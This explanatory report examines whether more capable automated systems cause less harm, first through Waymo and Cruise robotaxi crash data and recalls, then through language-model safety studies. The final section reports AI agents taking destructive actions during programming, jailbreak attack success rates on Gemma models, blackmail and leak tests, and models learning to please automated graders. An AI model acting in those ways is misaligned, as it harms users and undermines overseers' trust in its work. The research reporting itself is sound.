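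The result depends heavily on which crashes the researchers judged reportable. Only 25 of the 64 crashes were clearly reportable, and the researchers cautiously included the doubtful cases as well. Counting only the 25 would make Waymo's rate 88% lower than the human one, while counting all 372 driverless Waymo crashes in the sample, however trivial, would make it about 83% higher. To check their judgments, the researchers looked for signs of police involvement, such as a police report or an investigation, and found them in 16% of the crashes they had judged not reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 68% of the reportable ones. The judgments therefore match police involvement fairly well, and if anything they overstate how many of these crashes reached the police.

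Waymo said the study validated its own earlier analysis, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). The two agree closely on injury crashes, for which Teoh and colleagues found an 81% reduction, compared with Waymo's 82%. The 68% figure also includes crashes that hurt nobody.

The two results agree partly by luck, because the underlying rates are far apart. Waymo's method gives 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.67 for its cars, while the IIHS method gives 1.49 and 0.28. Waymo adds unreported crashes to the human rate and counts nearly every alleged injury in crashes involving its cars. IIHS does not adjust the human rate and excludes Waymo crashes that a person would probably not have reported. Both rates are about two and a half times as high under Waymo's method, so the ratio between them is nearly the same.

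### Why San Francisco and Austin look worse

| Difference from human drivers | Reportable crashes (IIHS) | Injury crashes (IIHS) | Injury crashes (Waymo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −76% | −81% | −71% |
| Los Angeles | −71% | −77% | −65% |
| San Francisco | −35% | −76% | −90% |
| Austin | +4% | No Waymo crashes | −84% |

The Austin figure in the first column is very unreliable because it is based on only two reportable Waymo crashes in 555,000 miles. Human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate. The 84% in the last column is much more reliable because Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin by June 2026.

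San Francisco's 35% comes from 25 crashes in 16 million miles, and geography is probably part of the explanation. Teoh and colleagues had human mileage only for the whole urban area, which includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo drove mainly in San Francisco itself. Waymo's location-weighted benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, over five times the 1.27 that IIHS used. Correcting for unreported crashes raises a benchmark by about half, so most of that gap must come from the choice of area and weights. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction alone accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two benchmarks.

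Differences in police reporting probably explain some of the rest. Injury crashes made up 53% of human crashes in the San Francisco area but only 29% in Phoenix. Arizona requires a report when damage reaches $300 and California when it reaches $1,000, so California's records may leave out more minor crashes. Teoh and colleagues judged Waymo's crashes by the same standard everywhere, which would make Waymo look worse wherever the police record fewer minor human crashes. This fits the second column, where the three cities with Waymo injury crashes are only five points apart, though there were just 14 such crashes.

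In San Francisco, the choice of area affects how large the benefit is more than whether there is one. Waymo's injury rate there is still about 64% lower than the IIHS human rate corrected only for underreporting.

### Did the risk move to the driver behind?

Waymo divides its injury crashes by type, which allows a direct test of whether harm moved.

| Injury crashes through June 2026 | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Change |
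|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| All others | 20 | 3 | −85% |

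No type of crash happened more often than expected, as at least one should have if driverless cars had moved harm from one type to another. Front-to-rear crashes fell by 48%, but their share of the total grew from about a sixth to about half because other types fell further.

Jang's study shows how easily a change in the shares of different crash types could mislead. It covers every company that reports driverless crashes and compares their mix of crash types with that of human drivers. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half the human figure, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was roughly a fifth to a half of the human figure. Other types must therefore have had larger shares. Jang points out that this method needs no mileage data, but without that data it cannot show whether any type of crash became more or less common.

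Pedestrian injuries are especially important for this test because automatic emergency braking helped pedestrians much less than it helped people in cars. Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers did, and the percentage reduction was almost as large as at intersections. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars crashed with cyclists at a 19% higher rate than human drivers, but that figure came from three crashes. Waymo's later count of nine injury crashes with cyclists, where 65 were expected, outweighs it.

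The front-to-rear row combines crashes in which the Waymo car hits the vehicle ahead with crashes in which another driver hits the Waymo car from behind. A robotaxi that brakes more abruptly than people expect could almost eliminate the first kind while causing more of the second.

Teoh and colleagues separated rear-end crashes in which a Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead from those in which it was hit from behind. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead in two reportable crashes, a rate 91% lower than for human drivers. They were hit from behind in 13, a rate 40% lower. The risk therefore does not appear to have shifted to following drivers. But the margin of error for the 40% figure runs from 65% lower to 3% higher, so there may have been no improvement in crashes of the second kind.

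Waymo's larger data set suggests that the number of hits from behind may have stayed about the same in more severe crashes. Each rear-end crash between human drivers involves one striking car and one struck car, so about half of the 169 expected crashes, or 85, would be hits from behind. Jang found that in fairly severe rear-end crashes, nearly all of them Waymo's, the automated car struck another vehicle 0.114 times for every time it was struck. Applying that ratio to Waymo's 88 injury crashes gives about 79 hits from behind, slightly fewer than expected. For crashes with an airbag deployment, the same calculation gives 31 hits from behind, compared with about 29 expected.

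These estimates are rough because Jang's ratio comes from 2021 to 2024, but neither shows a clear change. Front-to-rear crashes seem to have fallen almost entirely because Waymo's cars rarely hit other vehicles. There is no good evidence that harm moved to the drivers behind them, though those drivers may not have benefited much.

### Empty cars

A robotaxi often travels empty between passengers, whereas a human-driven car always has someone in it who could be hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 reportable crashes involved an empty car. Of those, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes with people on board. Some of the reduction in injuries therefore comes from having fewer people in the cars.

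Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone, inside or outside its car, and that its airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied. Crashes with an airbag deployment fell by 82%, as did crashes with injuries, which is good evidence that empty cars do not explain most of the benefit. Empty cars also cannot explain the 68% reduction in the IIHS study, which includes crashes without injuries.

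Jang's figures can be used to estimate how much empty cars lower Waymo's injury rate. Of fairly severe driverless crashes, 28% injured someone, rising to 44% when the driverless car was occupied. If every Waymo car had carried a passenger and injuries rose in the same proportion, the company's injury rate would be about 1.04 per million miles instead of 0.67, still 72% lower than the human benchmark. This estimate is rough because trips with passengers may take different routes at different times.

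Putting fewer people at risk is also a benefit, as Teoh and colleagues acknowledge, although extra traffic could reduce or reverse it. Waymo argues that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel its safety gain, and it considers such an increase unrealistic. This understates Waymo's case for trips that replace human driving. Its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, so they would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before injuries rose. Trips that replace a bus ride or a walk remove no human driving to offset their own crashes.

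### Waymo's own miles and words

Waymo supplies the mileage in both analyses, and nobody outside the company measures it. NAMIC's *Statement of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies* (2026), which the American insurers' group submitted to the US Senate, mentions "legitimate questions" about how complete and reliable industry-reported data are. A modest error would not change the conclusion, because Waymo would have to be overstating its miles more than threefold for its true rate of reportable crashes to match the human rate. Waymo also publishes the crashes it counted and its miles by small area, so other researchers can repeat the calculation.

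The companies also write the crash descriptions that Teoh and colleagues relied on. Jang had a language model read such descriptions and compared its answers with separate data on which part of each vehicle made contact. The contact data showed the automated car as the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven. The wording evidently tends to present the automated car as the one that was hit. The three IIHS researchers may have been harder to mislead, but the wording makes their count of only two Waymo cars running into the vehicle ahead less certain. Jang used the contact data for the rear-end ratio and still found that automated cars rarely ran into the vehicle ahead.

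In an April letter, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to keep one record per crash, require companies to report monthly mileage by location and stop them from redacting entire descriptions. NAMIC supports a bill that would require companies to report both their mileage and incidents that crash rates miss, such as cars stopping unexpectedly or blocking emergency vehicles.

### Too few miles to settle deaths

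The human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had about one fatal crash in its 50 million miles. It had none, which is very weak evidence that its fatal crash rate is lower.

At the same rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026. Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes because, it says, it has not driven far enough to detect a significant difference. Its serious-injury category, which includes deaths, contains about three crashes, so at most about three were fatal, unless there was another for which Waymo could not obtain the police report. If Waymo's fatal crash rate matched that of human drivers, three or fewer would occur by chance about 15% of the time, though zero would be strong evidence of a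 benefit.

Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its system in place of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This shows that the system could prevent many deaths in the kinds of crashes human drivers already have, but a simulation of those crashes cannot reveal fatal mistakes that only an automated car would make.

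Teoh and colleagues caution that a crash rate below the human average does not by itself make a driverless car "safe", because the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Comparing Waymo with careful drivers would be a harder test, but nobody knows how many miles careful drivers drive.

### Insurance claims and newer cars

The reinsurance company Swiss Re has worked with Waymo on a comparison with human drivers that uses liability claims instead of police reports. In a liability claim, someone seeks payment from the insured party for damage or injury. In the first study, which covered 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims.

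The second study covered 25.3 million miles and added a harder benchmark, cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring driverless cars, gives the results.

| Waymo's liability claims | Compared with all human drivers | Compared with drivers of the newer cars |
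|---|---|---|
| Property damage | −88% | −86% |
| Injury | −92% | −90% |

The small gap between the columns implies that drivers of the newer cars had about 14% fewer property damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, so newer cars explain little of Waymo's advantage. However, liability claims depend on who was to blame. Waymo's cars rarely hit anyone else, so its liability claims should fall by more than its crashes do.

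Insurers want more evidence of this kind before they change their prices. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, an American insurers' association, is asking for "credible claims data" on how often automated cars crash, how severe and costly the crashes are, and what causes them. APCIA (2026), another such association, wants its members to be able to identify which driving systems and software a vehicle carries. The second Swiss Re study covered less than a tenth of the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026.

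## Cruise and Waymo: failures that crash rates do not capture

On the night of October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi owned by General Motors' Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then pulled over with the pedestrian trapped underneath. A crash count would show one injury crash whether or not the car had moved again, so it misses the extra injury that the automation caused. Waymo's cars have since driven into closed work zones and past stopped school buses. Crash counts miss almost all of these events because the cars didn't hit anything.

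### How a safety maneuver dragged a pedestrian

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from a legal report and an engineering review, both commissioned by Cruise. The empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light next to a Nissan with a human driver. The light turned green, and both cars were accelerating across the intersection when a pedestrian entered the far crosswalk against the signal.

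| Seconds before or after the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk and crosses the robotaxi's lane |
| −4.7 | The pedestrian stops in the Nissan's lane because of oncoming traffic |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | The pedestrian lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering |
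| 0 | The robotaxi hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph |
| +1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| +1.83 | The robotaxi moves off again to pull over |
| +8.8 | The robotaxi comes to rest |

The Nissan's driver fled, and the legal report stresses that the crash would not have happened without that driver. Koopman calls this "narrowly true" but points to earlier failures by the robotaxi. It more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that the lane would be clear in time. The software also predicted that the paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian could meet, but did not account for a possible collision between them. Braking as soon as the pedestrian landed in the robotaxi's lane would have avoided contact. According to the engineering review, a person could not have reacted that fast, so a human driver might also have hit the pedestrian.

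A human driver would probably not have dragged the pedestrian. The engineering review acknowledged that an alert driver would have noticed an impact and stopped to investigate. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software based its response to a collision partly on where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The car sometimes stayed where it was, but in many cases pulled out of traffic to reduce risk and disruption. Here the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and commanded the car to pull over.

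The car started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped only because a wheel slipping against the pedestrian's body triggered a fault response. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

A side camera had the pedestrian's legs in view the whole time. Cruise's remote staff could see and hear the scene within five seconds, but by then the car was already pulling over. A short wait for their instructions could have prevented the dragging. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to clear the road quickly because of intense criticism of cars that had stalled and blocked traffic. If so, an attempt to reduce traffic blockages made another kind of harm worse.

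Cruise then left the dragging out of its first report to NHTSA. More than 100 people at the company, including the chief executive, knew about it by the time Cruise talked to regulators and the press. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, says Cruise did not mention the dragging when they met the day after the crash. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on October 24. Cruise soon paused its whole driverless fleet and recalled the software in 950 cars. The chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24% of its workforce. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) cites a press report that Cruise paid the pedestrian more than $8 million.

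Researchers who relied on Cruise's first report would have learned that another driver started the crash, but not what the robotaxi did next.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to EVWire. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases the following spring in which its cars drove into freeway work zones. Six were in Phoenix, one on April 11 and five on April 19, when cars drove past signs marking ramps closed for planned construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken steps to improve how the cars responded to closures.

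On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. The Washington Times (2026) quoted one passenger as saying the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge". Waymo took its cars off freeways the next day. It gave two causes, which could overlap: the software had failed to recognize the work zone, or it had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. With the second cause, a car could have detected the cones and still entered the closed lane.

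On June 8, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 cars. The software update helped the cars detect work zones, gave those zones higher priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures and let remote staff do more if a car entered one. It started installing the update on June 16, began returning to freeways on June 25 and had updated every driverless car by June 29.

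The problem came back in the fall. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. In one early November incident, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

Around the same time, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass a police "traffic break". In this maneuver, patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back, often to let crews clear debris or a crash ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The Waymo car drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

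California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. A spokesperson said they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering work zones where people were present, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. The DMV noted that the cars had entered these zones after the restrictions and corrective measures that followed the May incidents.

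Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. On November 19 Waymo filed a new recall covering 4,488 cars, apparently its entire fleet, and at the end of the month it was still working on a final fix. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

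### Why the June update did not hold

Known incidents were about as frequent after the update as before it, with 13 in 38 days in the spring and 11 in 40 days in the fall. The update may still have helped, because Waymo's fleet had grown by about a sixth and may have been driving more freeway miles. Without the freeway mileage figures, outsiders cannot tell whether incidents per mile fell.

Each remedy may have been too specific to the incidents that led to it. In Phoenix the closures were planned, so Waymo could try to route cars around them. That did not help in the Bay Area, where the cars had to interpret cones on the road. Waymo attributed the fall recall to unusual circumstances in which a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving in it. Crews can close a lane with many arrangements of cones, signs, flares, trucks or a patrol car, and software that handles most of them can still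 fail on the rest.

In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman had doubted after the June recall that the next fix would work. Koopman argued that restrictions on where cars may go are hard to rely on because a company cannot track every hazard as it appears. Koopman also asked whether a switch to end-to-end machine learning had made repairs harder. In that approach, a trained network goes from sensor data to driving decisions without hand-designed steps in between, so engineers cannot repair it by rewriting a single rule. Waymo has not publicly explained why the June update fell short, so Koopman's question remains open.

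Rare faults are also hard to test for. Suppose, for illustration, that cars entered a closed lane once per million freeway miles before the update, and that the fleet drives 200,000 freeway miles a week. By the formula used above for Tesla's robotaxis, Waymo would need 3 million miles without an incident, or 15 weeks, to be confident that the rate had fallen at all. Waymo returned to freeways nine days after it began installing the update. Simulation can replace some of this driving, but only with scenes that engineers think to include.

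### School buses, hand signals, floods and dark traffic lights

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too soon after stopping for these buses.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the problem to a software update. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, so the car drove on. Like Cruise's pull-over maneuver, the feature was meant to keep the car from obstructing traffic.

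Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behavior between September 25 and November 14, and no collisions. Its cars were driving about two million miles a week at the time, according to NHTSA, so they received about one citation for every 1.2 million miles. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before deciding on the recall, but the filing doesn't give a rate for them.

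Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17, 2025, but incidents continued. According to The Robot Report, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passings of school buses in the 2025–26 school year, including five after Waymo had told the district that updates would solve the problem. In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports another six incidents in Atlanta. The NTSB is investigating incidents in Austin in January 2026, including one involving a bus on a special-needs route.

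On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 cars. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March 2026. Later changes may explain this, but schools were also closed for part of that time, and police do not see every violation.

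Waymo's other recall of November 19 covered cars that might not stay stopped after obeying a hand signal from an officer directing traffic, according to 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026). The recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A human driver would normally assume the officer was still there. Waymo had finished updating the software on November 6, before it filed the recall.

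On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says the car detected water that might be impassable but only slowed down. That day, Waymo began keeping all 3,791 driverless cars off faster roads when and where the flood risk was high. It was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the recall in May. Later that month it suspended service in Atlanta because of floods, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026).

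Robotaxis can also cause harm by stopping. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stalled in the streets. Cruise had similar trouble in the city before the dragging, and Koopman notes that its cars had repeatedly interfered with emergency crews. After a Cruise car collided with a fire truck in August 2023, injuring the robotaxi's passenger, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet. The Standing General Order covers only crashes, so it provides no national count of stalled robotaxis or delayed emergency crews. If a stationary robotaxi delayed an ambulance and the patient died as a result, the death could be missing from all crash data.

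### One error in every car

All of Waymo's cars run much the same software, so when one makes a mistake, others in the same situation are likely to make it too. This would explain why seven cars entered work zones in the Bay Area on one day and five did so in Phoenix on another. Human drivers can follow one another into a closed lane, but their mistakes are mostly independent.

An average rate does not show this difference. Suppose 20 cars pass each road closure in a city. If each human driver independently has a 1% chance of entering by mistake, the average is 0.2 mistakes per closure, and the chance of five or more at the same closure is less than one in 500,000. Now suppose the cars are robotaxis with a shared fault that, at 1% of closures, makes all 20 drive in among the workers. The average is still 0.2 mistakes per closure.

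The school bus failure also shows that when cars share software, one update can make a whole fleet worse at something it used to do well. The August release changed the cars' general ability to predict what others will do, and the fault appeared in one rare situation where that ability interacted with an older feature. The fleet's average crash rate could have improved at the same time.

Many of these failures happened in scenes that most people find easy. Hogan, who had never heard of a traffic break before moving to California, was confused by the first one but slowed down and stayed behind the police. Hogan argues that driving is partly a social activity and that an officer's improvised signal can override the posted rules. This helps explain how Waymo's cars can crash far less often than human drivers and still fail in ways that look absurd. They avoid common human errors, such as failing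 to look, but can misread what other people intend.

The risk often falls on people who don't benefit from the ride, such as road workers, police officers and children getting off a bus. Police also have to chase, block or redirect the cars, and cities pay for that time. If robotaxis increase these burdens while reducing ordinary crashes, they have moved some harm, although so far it has mostly been risk, delay and extra work rather than injuries.

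Shared software also has a large advantage, because a company can correct every car within days. It took carmakers, insurers and the government years to teach people how to use anti-lock brakes.

| Problem | Cars recalled | Response | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 3,067 | Software update in 13 days, November 2025 | More violations, and a new federal query |
| Flooded roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive, same day, April 2026 | Service suspended in Atlanta in May |
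| Freeway work zones | 3,871 | Software update in 14 days, June 2026 | At least 11 more incidents in the fall |
| Officers' hand signals | 4,488 | Software update complete by November 6, 2026 | Too recent to judge |
| Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Freeway rides paused, November 2026 | No final fix by the end of the month |

The table shows that Waymo can install fixes quickly, but not that they work. Koopman counts three quick fixes that failed, for school buses, floods and work zones, and the fall incidents came after a fourth attempt. Waymo's ability to stop its cars is more reliable. It could take them all off the freeway, which nobody could do with human drivers who misread road closures.

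### How large are these harms?

These failures are few compared with the injury crashes Waymo appears to have prevented. Through June 2026, its cars had about 840 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The incidents above total about 50 known cases: 24 work zone entries, 25 school bus passings, one flooded road and one collision after an officer's signal. Even if every case had injured someone, together they would have offset only about 6% of that benefit. Other cases surely went unreported, but the total would have to be more than 16 times the known number, all with injuries, to erase the benefit.

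A more serious fault could have a much larger effect if nobody corrected it. Cruise estimated that a collision like the one in October 2023, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have had between 3 and 27 such collisions over the 271 million miles they had driven by June 2026. Waymo's cars had about 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had, so a single fault like Cruise's could offset from 5% to half of that gain. This comparison is rough because it applies one company's fault to another company's fleet, and some of those collisions would not cause serious injuries.

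Waymo's effect on deaths is the greatest uncertainty, because its cars have not yet driven far enough to show that they reduce fatal crashes. One robotaxi driving at speed into a road crew could kill several people. The lack of injuries so far is reassuring, but two dozen work zone entries are too few to show that the risk is low.

The figure of 840 crashes avoided also comes from a comparison that excludes freeways, so there is no measured freeway benefit to weigh against the work zone failures. This makes California's order easier to defend, since it leaves Waymo's cars on city streets, where the evidence of a benefit is strong. The order may still do some harm, because trips that would have used the freeway now take surface streets, where crashes are more frequent per mile, and some passengers may drive themselves instead.

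## General AI models: do more capable ones cause less harm?

Developers train language models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, on huge amounts of text to answer questions, write code and do many other tasks. They can turn a model into an AI agent by giving it tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run commands on a computer. These systems have become much more capable, and many people expect that to make them safer.

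The strong form of the assumption is that making a model more capable makes it less harmful by itself. The weak form is that capability makes safety easier to achieve, but someone still has to do the work. A capable model that behaves badly is evidence against the strong form but not necessarily against the weak one.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues accept part of the strong form, writing that more capable systems "are less likely to cause random accidents" but could do more harm if used maliciously. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests models' tendency toward dangerous behavior, rejects the idea that safety is "an emergent property of increased general capability". The weak form underlies some of Anthropic's research on alignment, which means getting a system to do what its developers and users intend. In August 2026, Anthropic described having Claude train other models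 to do better on public alignment tests, so that safety research could "keep pace" as AI begins to build itself.

### Why capability might help, and why it might not

A more capable model should make fewer mistakes and interpret vague instructions better. It may also detect that a command will delete someone's files, where a weaker model would miss the danger and run it.

But a system can understand what people want without acting on it. Ren and colleagues collected the common arguments for and against the idea that more capable AI is safer. One argument invokes King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. If an agent's goal leaves out something people care about, an agent better at reaching that goal may sacrifice more of it. Another is that a system's skills may carry over to a new situation when its intended goal does not. They thought such arguments were a poor guide on either side,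 so they measured how capability and safety scores were related.

### What Safetywashing measured

They took 26 chat models and their results on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and combined the results into one score per model:

**Capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂**

Here *z* is a model's result on one test, rescaled so that every test has the same average and spread. The weights *w* spread the models' total scores as widely as possible. This single score captured 71% of the variation in the chat models' results. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of +1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

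Scores on two popular alignment tests rose with capability. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. For comparison, capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another.

Ren and colleagues concluded that these tests mostly measured capability again, because people prefer intelligent answers. A supporter of the strong form could instead say the results show that smarter models are better aligned. Ren and colleagues used the word "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as progress on safety. Scores on many of the other safety tests they examined also rose with capability, but some did not, and it was hard to predict which would.

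*PropensityBench* later used the Chatbot Arena ranking, by then called LMArena, as its measure of capability. The votes behind that ranking have therefore served as evidence of alignment in one study and of capability in another.

### Later tests found no steady relation

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured capability with two knowledge exams. Models that scored higher completed more retail service tasks, with a correlation of 0.60. Their scores were much less consistently related to safety.

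| What the test rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Answers that graders prefer (MT-Bench) | +0.79 |
| Answers that people prefer (Chatbot Arena) | +0.62 |
| Avoiding dangerous behavior (*PropensityBench*) | +0.10 |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (Wang and colleagues) | −0.44 with 21 models, −0.16 with 40 |
| Refusing harmful requests despite tricks (Wang and colleagues) | +0.08 with 21 models, +0.34 with 41 |

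A correlation of 0.10 means that capability accounts for about 1% of the variation in safety. The changes in the last two rows could be due to chance. Small samples can easily mislead. When Wang and colleagues compared seven models, two of their safety tests seemed to conflict, with a correlation of −0.64, but the relation vanished with 18 models.

A model's developer mattered more consistently than its capability. Wang and colleagues found that, after adjusting for capability, differences between developers accounted for about a third of the variation in how models ranked on blackmail and leaks, and more than half of the variation in how they ranked on refusing harmful requests. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that capability determines safety, though it does not prove that the developers' methods caused the differences.

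A test can also make weak models look safe. AgentHarm, which Wang and colleagues included, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails gets a good score. Llama 3.1 8B had the best safety score of 18 models on that test and the second-lowest score on one of the knowledge exams. It may have refused more often or been less able to complete the harmful tasks.

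Comparing models from the same developer avoids some of these problems. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests how well models apply human rights to people's actual circumstances, and scores capability separately from the risk of harm. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.11 higher on avoiding harm.

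All these figures come from tests, and none measures harm in use. They are enough to reject the general rule that more capable models cause less harm, but they leave open whether capability reduces particular kinds of harm.

### Mistakes: a lower rate and much more use

The strong form of the claim that more capable models cause less harm has the most support for accidental mistakes. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety report for its Mythos Preview model, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed one test of agents in 25.0% of cases and the newer Mythos Preview in 0.8%. It also reports that in a harder test, where the start of the model's response was already written for it, the rate of destructive actions during programming was 40–48% for Opus 4.6 and 18–25% for Mythos Preview.

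The improvement was therefore about 31-fold in one test and about twofold in the other. Capability may not explain all of it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic also changed its safety training over this period.

These are rates per test case, so total harm also depends on how much people use the agents. Doubling use would cancel a twofold improvement, but not a 31-fold one. Use has grown quickly. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, with signs of work by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. The number of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, doubled between January and mid-February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

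The harm from each mistake may also grow as people give agents longer tasks, because an agent that works longer before anyone checks can build more on an early error. Half of Claude Code's runs end within about 45 seconds, and that has barely changed. But the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Mistakes per task have probably fallen, then, but the test results cannot show whether total harm from mistakes has fallen too.

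### Misuse: skill and refusal pull in opposite directions

In misuse, a person wants to cause harm and the model supplies some of the skill, so a more capable model can be more dangerous even if it makes no mistakes. The developer can train the model to refuse, or try to keep it from learning the skill.

Newer generations of models have not always been better at refusing harmful requests. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) used an automated search to find prompts that would get Google's Gemma models to give harmful answers. These attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time against Gemma 2, 33.7% against Gemma 3 and 12.3% against Gemma 4. Mitra ran the search only three times per model, and the results for Gemma 2 varied widely, but every run against Gemma 3 had a higher success rate than any run against the other two.

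A model's size predicts its safety no better than its generation does. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found no general relation between a model's size and its resistance to attack. Larger models were safer in the Gemma family but less safe in the Llama and Qwen families.

Refusal and skill combine in a simple way:

**Successful misuse per request = share of requests accepted × share completed**

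Suppose an old model accepts 30% of harmful requests and completes 30% of those, so 9% succeed. Its successor accepts only 12% but completes 75% of those, so 9% still succeed. The new model's greater skill offsets its more frequent refusals. The harmful tasks it completes may also be more serious.

### Misbehavior: learning to please the grader

A model can also do harm that nobody asked for. One possible cause is reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training reinforces the behavior that scored well. The model may learn to do what its developers want or whatever the grader rewards. Its behavior looks the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

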